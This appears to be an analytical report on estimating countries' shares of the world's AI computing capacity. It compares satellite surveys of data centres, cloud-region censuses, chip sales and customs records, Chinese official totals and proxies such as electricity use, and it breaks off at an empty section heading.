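The first entry for the Emirates is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with a completion date of 2030 and an estimated 20 million H100 equivalents. The second is Stargate UAE, with 2.5 million. Stargate UAE is part of the same campus, so the ranking probably includes it twice.

Half of the American total comes from a single rumoured campus. In February 2025 the press reported that Meta was considering a campus that could cost more than $200 billion. Epoch AI recorded it at 20 million H100e, rated it "Unlikely" and noted that the plans would very probably change. TRG Datacenters does not list the clusters it used, but the American figure could not come close to 39.7 million without this one.

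The speeds of these future sites are also guesses. Nobody had announced which chips most of the largest sites would use, so Epoch AI's staff estimated their speeds from the planned electricity supply and the expected year of completion. The totals therefore depend on the assumptions that the sites will open and that chips will keep improving until then.

Counting planned systems greatly changes the shares. The United States has 50% of the ranking's top-ten total, the Emirates 29% and China 0.5%. Pilz and colleagues, using an earlier version of the same dataset without the planned systems, had put China at 15%. None of the 23 large planned entries is in China. Gulf governments and American companies announce their projects years ahead to attract investors and customers, while Chinese owners have reason to avoid the attention of American regulators. The ranking may be a fair guide to who announced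 the biggest projects in 2025, but TRG Datacenters presented it as the computing power that countries already had.

### Measuring data centres from satellites

Satellite images can show whether an announced data centre exists and whether it is working. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs rows of chillers or cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which launched a second database in November 2025, says that equipment on this scale is hard to hide.

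Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the procedure. Researchers learn of a site from news, company statements, social media or permits, and then find it in satellite images. They look for three things that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and the fans on each one, and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then gives the amount of heat each unit can remove:

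*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead accounts for the heat that lights and power supplies also give off. To get the number of chips, the researchers divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the surrounding servers and network. They often don't know which chips a data centre contains, so they assume the types its owner was buying about three months earlier.

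The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. In other cases with an independent figure, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of the same figures. Epoch AI's wider analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

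The larger errors come from misidentifying the cooling equipment. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, and a single data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Companies' own statements can also be unreliable. Musk announced that xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, had reached 1 gigawatt, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a satellite image published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications, and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

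On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The earlier list covered only 10–20%, but the higher coverage does not yield better national shares. Most of the sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI accepts smaller sites elsewhere to balance the coverage, so national totals from the database would partly reflect where the researchers had looked.

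### One Chinese site in detail

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies the method to a campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, where Huawei owns the chips. Workers began clearing land in its north, west and south zones in October 2023. Only the west and south zones later gained enough cooling for AI work.

It was harder to find out when a building started running. A satellite camera can record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. Epoch AI found such smears at Building 1 in June 2025. In March 2026 it saw water vapour above that building's cooling towers, a sign that they were still in use. Building 4 had towers by then, but there was no vapour and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it until May 2026, when the fans were turning and cars were parked in front. It added Building 5 to the count in August.

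The three buildings had an estimated 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power. The dates are more certain than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and it multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider Horinger development area. If Huawei fills its racks faster than the area's average, the estimate is too low.

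Ben Cottier's study of the Horinger site, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, put its compute at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the Memphis site had reached about 1,112,000 H100e and 946 megawatts of IT power by August 2026. Horinger's 81,000 H100e is 7% of that compute, but by electricity Horinger is 18% as large. The percentages differ because the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 supply about 1,180 H100e per megawatt and Huawei's chips about 480. The Abu Dhabi entry in the misread ranking was based on an assumed 4,000 H100e per megawatt.

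Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100e in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. It expects Colossus 2, the American site, to reach 1,824,000 in early 2027. If both forecasts hold, Horinger's capacity as a share of Colossus 2's will have fallen to about 6% by early 2027.

These ratios compare two sites rather than two countries, and Horinger may not be the largest site in China. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt data centre and switched on part of it. At Horinger's density, a full gigawatt of IT power would supply about 480,000 H100e, six times as much as Horinger. Bloomberg's report relies on one unnamed person, and the experience with Colossus 2 suggests waiting for images of the cooling equipment before accepting it.

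### Counting cloud regions

Cloud companies are secretive about how many chips they have, but they have to tell customers where the chips are. A customer renting AI chips chooses a cloud region and can see which types of chip are available there. A region is a group of linked data centres that the provider usually names after a nearby city.

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) used this information for an October 2023 census of the cloud regions of three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Together they had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these regions, in 30 countries, offered Nvidia GPUs suitable for AI.

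| | Regions with any AI GPU | With the V100 (2017) | With the A100 (2020) | With the H100 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 17 | 18 | 8 |
| All other countries | 52 | 45 | 21 | 1 |

If every cloud region with a GPU counts equally, China had 27% of the world total and the United States had 22%. The United States was ahead of China in newer chips, with 38% of the regions that had A100s and eight of the nine that had H100s; the ninth was in the Netherlands. Export controls explain China's lack of H100s, but not why most other countries also had older chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggested that new chips may reach American data centres first because they are close to Nvidia and its biggest customers.

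A region counts once whether it has a hundred chips or fifty thousand, so these counts don't measure shares of compute. The researchers interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, and none could or would provide quantities. The experts generally agreed that an American region probably had more chips of a given type than a region elsewhere. The census also left out Google's TPUs, other custom chips, and private clusters such as Meta's. The experts' view and these omissions suggest that the census understated the American lead.

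Its results are more useful for showing which governments have legal power over AI compute, since a government can send inspectors to a data centre on its own territory and make the operator check who is training what. Lehdonvirta and colleagues therefore sorted countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training models, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to running finished ones, and a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud AI compute. Most countries were in the last group.

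Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated their survey in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) with nine providers, which together had about 70% of the global market. They examined how much AI compute each country had on its territory, and the nationalities of the companies that owned the data centres and supplied the chips. They found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suited to training. The increase from 30 countries in the first survey is not good evidence that AI compute had spread, because the second survey covered three more providers.

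The choice of providers affects counts by ownership even more. All six companies in the first census were American or Chinese, so every region it recorded in Japan, Germany or Brazil belonged to a foreign company. The census left out local providers such as France's OVH.

### Foreign operators and the Gulf campuses

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public reports to identify the operators of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects that reportedly involved AI. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, though the researchers thought this was an underestimate because Chinese data are scarce.

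The 48% is probably a low estimate as well, because projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the value, and the American share of the rest was three-quarters. But investment is only a rough substitute for compute, since it includes land and construction, and many of the listed data centres do little AI work. The list also includes projects that may never open, which was the flaw in the 2025 ranking.

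An operator's nationality matters because a government can give orders to companies based in its territory, even about machines abroad. Export controls apply when a chip is sold or shipped, whereas an operator can shut out a customer years later. Richardson and colleagues conclude that a country can build data centres at home and still leave a foreign government with considerable influence over them.

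In the October 2023 census, the Emirates had three cloud regions, none of which offered AI GPUs. In May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents attended the unveiling of the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and several American companies are to help operate. Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI's Stargate venture as the owner of Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt part of the campus, and OpenAI as its user. If Stargate UAE opens on those terms, its 2.5 million H100e will count as Emirati by location and American by ownership and use.

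Neither the Emirates nor the United States will have full control of the site. The Emirates could seize it, but the United States can refuse to license the next shipment of chips. Pilz and colleagues expected that the United States could block supplies to Gulf projects if they threatened its lead. Humain, a Saudi company, plans a site of up to 500 megawatts in its own country with chips from Nvidia and AMD, but the expansion still depends on the US government.

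Gulf investment can further divide the roles of host, owner and chip supplier between countries. France and the Emirates have announced a joint investment in a 1-gigawatt campus in France. Epoch AI's table lists the French developer Mistral as the user and Nvidia as the probable chip supplier, but does not list an owner. If Emirati investors end up owning the chips, France will host them and the US government will have power over the supply of new ones. A database with a single "country" column can record only one of these three countries.

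## Accounts built from chip sales and customs records

The sale of AI chips leaves traces in company accounts and customs records, even if the owner of the data centre that houses them discloses nothing. A few companies design nearly all of the world's AI chips, and most of them report to shareholders. Analysts can therefore start with the number of chips sold and work out who bought them or where they went. Epoch AI has datasets on chip sales and owners and, since October 2026, one on imports.

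### From revenue to chips

Most chip companies publish their revenue but not the number of chips they sell. For Nvidia, the largest, Epoch AI works back from the revenue:

*chips sold = revenue from a type of chip ÷ average price of that type*

The calculation starts with Nvidia's reported revenue from data centre computing, which came to $111 billion for February to October 2025. It subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip models using executives' comments to investors. In the spring of 2025, for instance, Nvidia said that its newest generation, Blackwell, made up nearly 70% of its data centre computing revenue. Finally, the calculation converts the chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e).

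The chip price is the weakest input, because analysts piece it together from press reports and each other's estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the earlier H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But Epoch AI's reading of the accounts suggests that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Some customers also bought whole servers, so part of the revenue paid for other components.

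Google's TPUs require a longer calculation, since Google designs them but buys them from Broadcom at a private price. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $7–7.5 billion on them in 2024. It then estimates what each chip costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

*price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%, so the same spending would buy 43% more chips at the lower price.

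The Chinese figures come from a mixture of sources. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer now in the database, reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. About 110,000 of these were for data centres, with combined computing power of only 29,000 H100e. For Huawei, a much bigger producer, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' counts, which for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

Companies occasionally disclose actual figures that show how accurate the estimates were. According to Huang, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, while the model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Errors of 8% and 15% are respectable for outsiders, but a Blackwell provides about 2.5 H100e of compute, so the 460,000 that the model missed could amount to almost 1.2 million H100e, about as much as all Chinese companies owned at the time. The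 shortfall in compute would be smaller if many of the missed chips were the weakest Blackwell version, which is one explanation Epoch AI suggests.

The first estimate for Amazon was much less accurate. In January 2026 the database put total deliveries of Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip, at 2.5 million. Researchers based this on the size of two large data centres and a guess about the share of Amazon's chips in them. In the data table published with Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, they wrote that they were relatively confident the number exceeded 2 million. In February Amazon said that it had 1.4 million.

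After that correction, Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of them sold that year. This is the closest available estimate of the world's installed stock. The total of 15 million that The Decoder reported in January 2026 used incomplete data for the last quarter of 2025. The newer total omits some chip designers, which Epoch AI thinks supplied less than 10% of the world's compute. Those it names, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Cerebras, are all American, so including them would probably raise the American share slightly.

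### From chips to owners

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) divides the estimated chip sales among companies, using the companies' own statements and analysts' estimates. This division adds to the error already in the sales estimates. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build many of Nvidia's chips into servers and sell them, so even a perfect record of Nvidia's customers would not identify every final owner.

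Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's cumulative AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. American companies as a whole owned more, since these five do not include xAI or the smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share of Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers owned. American companies therefore owned at least 13 times as much AI compute as Chinese companies.

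Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute fell even as the amount they owned grew, because the rest of the world's stock grew faster. They owned about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly five times the 244,000 they owned at the beginning of 2024, according to Epoch AI figures relayed by the newsletter *Weekly*. If "the beginning of 2024" means the first quarter, the world total was then about 2.5 million H100e, and the Chinese share was about 10%, roughly twice what it was at the end of 2025.

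All these Chinese figures exclude smuggled chips. The dataset includes a smuggled Nvidia chip in the world total, because Nvidia sold it, but attributes it to an owner outside China. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise the Chinese share at the end of 2025 to about 9%. The 5% is therefore best read as the share that Chinese companies acquired openly.

### Following chips out of Taiwan

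Researchers can also use Taiwan's customs records to assign chips to countries without knowing who owns them. An advanced AI chip consists of several pieces of silicon, including processors and stacks of fast memory, which TSMC joins into a single unit by a process called advanced packaging. The memory and other parts may come from elsewhere, but nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. A chip that ends up in Texas or Malaysia was therefore almost certainly exported from Taiwan first, and customs officers there record the type of goods, their value and their destination.

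Taiwan's customs records cover most of the world's supply and can be checked against those of importing countries. Customs data also appear more often than company accounts. The Federal Reserve (2026) has published a monthly series of world AI-related imports that begins in January 2022, whereas Nvidia reports its revenue quarterly. A country's imports do not include the chips it makes for itself, so Epoch AI adds estimates of domestic production, which matters especially for China.

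The shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China come from the imports dataset and include the chips China makes itself. China's share is about 18% when measured by number of chips instead of speed.

| | What it counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners dataset | Compute by ownership | Stock at the end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% |
| Imports dataset | Compute by location | Deliveries since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |

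The American shares look almost the same, but the first figure covers only five companies, and some of their chips are in other countries. The gap between the Chinese shares is harder to explain. Smuggled chips could account for most of it if the customs data include them. Foreign companies also own some chips in China, and the two figures cover different periods.

The 72% share for the United States is close to the 75% in Pilz and colleagues' list of supercomputers for March 2025. The two methods use very different data, so their agreement is good evidence that the United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. They agree less on China, whose share in the list was 15%.

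### What customs records miss

Manufacturers send many chips to a third country, where workers assemble them into servers, before the chips reach the country that will use them. In the first half of 2026, Mexico supplied 34.5% of American server imports and Taiwan supplied 36%, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*.

Suppose Taiwan exports 100 units of compute: 45 to the United States, 35 to Mexico and 20 to other countries. Mexican factories put their 35 units into servers and send 33 of them north. The American share is 45% by first destination and 78% by final destination. Simply adding up everybody's imports would be wrong as well, because 33 of the units would count once in Mexico and again in the United States. An analyst has to subtract what each country sends on:

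*compute that stays = domestic production + imports − exports*

This formula requires identifying AI chips inside other products, because customs officers count a chip that arrives in a server as part of the server. Looking only at the customs category for chips therefore gives odd results. Trade statistics show the United States in rough balance with Taiwan in chips and in surplus with South Korea, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025), even though American AI companies depend on both countries for their hardware.

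Including servers solves that problem, but a server also contains ordinary processors, memory and cooling equipment. Customs records give its value in dollars but not its speed. To convert that value to H100e, an analyst needs to know which chips the server contains and how much of its price they account for, so these estimates are subject to the same uncertainty about prices as those based on sales data.

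Re-exports are even harder to follow when one of the two countries fails to record them. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats the gap as a possible sign of smuggling. The gap also makes national shares harder to calculate, because about $3 billion of servers would be counted in Malaysia using Malaysian records but in China using Chinese records.

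Chips that are not yet in use complicate counts by location. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. Since the sales dataset counts an H200 as one H100e, this stockpile was equal to about half of the compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. A count by location could reasonably put it in China, in a separate entry for Hong Kong, or in a category for chips not yet in use. Epoch AI also notes that companies usually sell finished chips weeks or months after the main parts are made, so customs and sales totals for the same quarter can differ.

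Retired chips are a smaller problem. Sales and customs records don't show when an owner scraps a chip, and Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. But its January 2026 table has only about 1.6 million H100e of sales for 2022 and 2023 combined, so scrapping all of those chips would have reduced the total at the end of 2025 by 8%. Retirement will matter more if growth slows, because old chips will then make up a larger part of the stock.

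### How much an error changes a share

Errors in these datasets, like the gaps in Pilz and colleagues' list, distort the shares only if they affect one country more than another. A wrong price for Nvidia's chips changes every buyer's count of them by the same proportion, but the mistake about Trainium2 inflated mainly the American total, because Amazon designs and owns those chips and has most of its data centres in the United States.

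Even so, errors in the estimate of a leader's compute change its share relatively little. If the estimate of American compute is 20% too high and all other estimates are correct, the true American share is about 68% instead of 72%, because correcting the American figure also reduces the world total. China's share is far more sensitive to errors in the Chinese figure. If China had twice as much compute as estimated, its share would be about 18% instead of 10%, and the American lead would fall from about 7 to 1 to less than 4 to 1. These datasets are therefore strong evidence that the United States is ahead of China, but much weaker evidence of the size of its lead.

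### How quickly the stock is growing

The faster the total stock of chips grows, the faster a country's share of new chips changes its share of the stock. Epoch AI has published two growth rates for the compute sold each quarter. The first, from January 2026 data, was 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI fitted this trend to quarterly sales, not to the stock, although the title refers to "global AI computing capacity".

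The second rate, from October 2026, is 2.5-fold growth a year since 2024, which means sales double every nine months. The two rates differ mainly because the earlier one includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to Epoch AI.

The earlier rate is also a little too high because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only in 2024. Epoch AI called the likely effect minimal because these companies accounted for less than 10% of production then. But in its own table, they supplied about 25% of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024. The newer rate avoids this problem because it starts in 2024.

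If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. In 2025 the stock was still growing slightly faster than sales, and it nearly tripled, from about 7 million H100e to about 20 million. In November 2026 Epoch AI put annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. There are some signs that sales growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times the roughly 13 million H100e sold in 2025, the cumulative total will be a little over 50 million by the end of the year.

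### How quickly a share can change

The United States appears to be taking a larger share of new compute than it holds of existing compute. 何 (2026), a journalist in Taiwan, reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, citing Epoch AI's analysis. Epoch AI's own summary gives the 72% and the 10% but not the 78%, and the news report mistakenly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington. The 78% figure is plausible but needs better confirmation.

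Suppose it is right, that the United States has 72% of the stock, and that it keeps taking 78% of additions. When the stock doubles from 100 units to 200, the American part rises from 72 units to 150, which is 75%. More generally, if *s* is the present share of the stock, *a* is the share of additions and the stock grows by a factor of *G*,

*new share = a − (a − s) ÷ G*

Each doubling of the stock halves the distance between the two shares. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the American share would change as follows:

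| Time | Size of the stock | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 72.0% |
| 9 months | 2 | 75.0% |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 75.6% |
| 2 years | 6.25 | 77.0% |
| 3 years | 15.6 | 77.6% |

The growth rate makes little difference over this range. After one year, the American share would be 75.0% if the stock doubled and 76.2% if it grew 3.3-fold. That share could not pass 78% unless the American share of additions rose again.

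The calculation can also be run backwards. If the 72% covers deliveries up to the middle of 2026, it includes the six months in which the United States took 78%. At 2.5-fold growth, about 37% of the stock would be less than six months old, so the American share at the end of 2025 would have been about 68.5%. 何 also mentions an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States held about 75% of "frontier" AI compute at the end of 2025. That 75% and the 72% probably measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the American share fell.

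The 78% is also not enough to show that the United States is pulling further ahead of China. The American lead in deliveries since 2022 was 7.2 to 1. That ratio rose in the first half of 2026 only if China took less than 10.8% of the additions (78 ÷ 7.2), and neither source gives China's share. The United States could have gained its extra share entirely from other countries. A shift in trade routes could also create an apparent gain, for example if analysts became better at tracing servers assembled in Mexico.

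The owners dataset gives a longer record of how a group's share of the stock approaches its share of additions. From the first quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, the world's stock of AI compute grew about eightfold. Chinese companies took about 5% of the additions and the five hyperscalers about 72%. By the end of that period, each group's share of the stock was within about a percentage point of its share of additions, so the shares would barely have changed after 2025 if new chips had continued to be divided the same way.

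A country starting from a low share would have to buy far more compute than before to catch up. If the total stock grows 2.5-fold a year, China could raise the share of compute located there from 10% to 20% in one year only by taking 27% of all new compute. If it took only 5% of new compute, its share would fall to 7% after a year, even though its own compute would have grown by 75%.

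## Official statistics and substitute measures

The estimates so far come from outsiders who infer them from announcements, company accounts and customs forms. A government can instead ask data centres what they have, and China's government publishes a national total several times a year. Where no such total exists, analysts often measure things that are easier to observe than AI chips, such as supercomputers, buildings or electricity.

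### China's official totals

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's "intelligent computing power", its term for AI compute, at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. The figure counts capacity by where it is installed. The ministry also said that 52 sites had more than 10,000 AI chips each.

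The announcement did not say which number format the total uses, and AI chips are often several times faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. For the end of 2024, the ministry reported 90 EFLOPS of AI compute out of 280 EFLOPS of total computing power, according to China Daily. *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025), published in People's Posts and Telecommunications News, put AI compute at 748 EFLOPS for the first quarter of 2025. China did not increase its AI compute eightfold in three months. The 748 EFLOPS for AI alone is also more than twice the government's 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS for all computing power.

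The most likely explanation is a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds. Tao (2025) states in *China's AI compute centers* that the next total, 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, is a 16-bit figure. IDC's estimate of 725 EFLOPS for the end of 2024, as reported by the journalist 谷, also fits the new series but not the old one.

A second jump is harder to explain. China's total was still 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, according to Gu's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (2025), but Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the year as a whole. The total had grown by only 5% in the spring of 2025. It grew by 18% in the first quarter of 2026, to the 1,882 EFLOPS reported in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and by 16% in the second quarter.

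China may really have installed 800 EFLOPS in the second half of 2025. At 16-bit speeds, that would be about 800,000 H100e, or 70% of the compute that Epoch AI estimated Chinese companies owned at the end of the year. Or the ministry may have started counting more data centres or changed the number format again. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could raise the total without any new chips, because many AI chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

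China's share looks modest by these totals. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so 1,590 EFLOPS is about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the roughly 20 million in the world at the end of 2025. If the total uses 8-bit speeds, the share is 4%. Chip accounts give just over 5% by ownership without smuggled chips and about 10% by location. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that China's National Data Administration published practically the same total and ranked the country second in the world.

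The totals also measure capacity rather than work done. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, wrote in its 2025 study of AI data centres, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, that the centres' workloads varied widely. It singled out sites led by local governments or state-owned platforms.

### CAICT's world shares

The much larger Chinese shares in circulation come from CAICT itself. Its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), an annual "Blue Book" on computing power, gives these shares for 2023:

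| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute | 43% | 33% |
| General-purpose computing | 36% | 28% |
| Supercomputers | 54% | 20% |
| All computing power | 41% | 31% |

By this account, the American lead in AI compute was only 1.3 to 1. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned about 10% of AI compute at almost the same time, in early 2024.

CAICT counted servers rather than chips:

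*AI compute = sum over the past six years of (AI servers shipped × average speed of that year's AI servers)*

It then gave the result in 32-bit operations per second, as 875 EFLOPS for the world and 289 for China. These figures are closest to a measure of shares by location, and the Chinese figures leave out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

A count of shipments gives a much higher total than a count of working data centres. The Blue Book reports both for China at the end of 2023. The ministry found 230 EFLOPS of computing power of all kinds in the country's infrastructure, while shipments implied 435. The gap was wider for AI. The ministry's 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 was less than a third of CAICT's figure for a year earlier, apparently in the same format. It would be only 10% of CAICT's world total, even though that total is older and therefore smaller. The two counts differ in scope, so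 the 10% isn't a proper share, but it shows how much of China's 33% depends on the method.

Server counts can also hide differences in quality. In 2023 China received about 330,000 of the world's 1.18 million AI servers, or 28%, but accounted for $9.4 billion of the $47 billion spent on them, or 20%. The average AI server cost about $28,000 in China and $44,000 elsewhere. Price is an imperfect guide to speed, but a country that buys cheaper servers probably gets slower ones. China's shares of servers and spending were both lower than CAICT's 33%.

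The cluster data suggest that China had a larger share of the world's AI compute around 2021 than it did later. If so, the six-year window, which starts four years before Epoch AI's chip data, raises China's measured share further. Measuring compute in 32-bit arithmetic may also raise it, because much of the improvement in recent AI chips has been in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

The Blue Book is more persuasive about the direction of change. It reports that the United States had overtaken China in AI compute. Its growth rates imply that AI compute nearly doubled worldwide in 2023 but grew by only 62% in China, so China's share must have fallen from about 40% to 33%. CAICT had no obvious reason to exaggerate that decline, and the chip accounts also indicate that China's share fell.

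CAICT's own publications give very different figures for Europe. The Blue Book gives Europe 15% of all computing power, whereas *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), CAICT's report on AI computing services, puts the European Union's own compute at only 3–5% of the world's. Some of the difference may come from the word "own", which could exclude the many European data centres that American companies operate.

### Rankings of supercomputers

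The TOP500, the voluntary list of supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues drew on, ranks machines by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. That precision suits weather forecasts and physics simulations, but AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a machine's rank is a poor guide to how fast it would train a model.

The World Bank's *Compute* reports that in June 2025 high-income countries hosted 86% of the supercomputers on the TOP500 list and 97% of their capacity. China is not a high-income country, so its share of that capacity was at most 3%. CAICT estimated China's share of supercomputing power at 20% for 2023, after supplementing the TOP500 with a Chinese ranking and information from manufacturers. Chinese centres have entered few new machines in the TOP500 in recent years, and readers can't tell from a ranking whether a country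 has no supercomputers or keeps them off the list.

Even with better Chinese participation, the supercomputer ranking would leave out most AI compute. By CAICT's count, supercomputers supplied only 25 of the world's 1,397 EFLOPS in 2023, less than 2%. The large American companies that own most AI chips have little reason to run a scientific test on them. Epoch AI notes that Germany, Japan and France have long been among the leaders in supercomputing but play marginal roles in AI clusters. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) adds that a machine's place in a ranking does not show that outside researchers can use it.

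The TOP500 list is better suited to questions about science. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) compares each country's total TOP500 capacity from 1995 to 2024 with its publications. Among papers combining AI with supercomputing, countries with more capacity produced more that were both novel and highly cited. But only about 1% of AI papers in 2024 acknowledged using a supercomputer, and the study cannot show that the machines caused the discoveries.

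### Buildings and electricity

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 data centres in the United States in 2025, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. The United States has 57% of the total for the 15 countries listed, and China has 5%. The American lead over China, 12 to 1, is close to the 13 to 1 in Epoch AI's ownership data only by coincidence, since the same count puts Germany ahead of China.

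Stanford HAI took the numbers from Cloudscene, a directory of data centres, and warns that they do not reflect size, computing capacity or use. They also seem to leave out many of China's data centres. According to Gu, the country had 10.85 million standard server racks in June 2025. Spread over 449 data centres, that would be about 24,000 racks each, far more than an ordinary data centre holds.

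Secure internet servers are an even looser substitute, because they handle encrypted web traffic and most do not need an AI chip. The World Bank reports that the United States hosted 50% of them in 2024, other high-income countries 41%, and the rest of the world, including China, 9%.

Electricity use at least reflects the size of a data centre. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the United States used 45% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024, China 25% and Europe 15%. By this measure, the American lead over China is only 1.8 to 1. The estimate covers all data centres, including those that store files, process payments and stream video, so a country with a large internet industry has a large share even if it has few AI chips.

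Differences between chips explain some of the remaining gap. The Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 supply about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt as Huawei's chips at Horinger. If those sites were typical of their countries, and both countries used the same share of their data-centre electricity for AI, a lead of 1.8 to 1 in electricity would become 4.4 to 1 in compute. This is a rough illustration, since both countries also have many older chips. Cooling also matters. In figures that Stanford HAI takes from Epoch AI, chips account for only 11.8 of the 29.6 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025.

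### How official users handle the gaps

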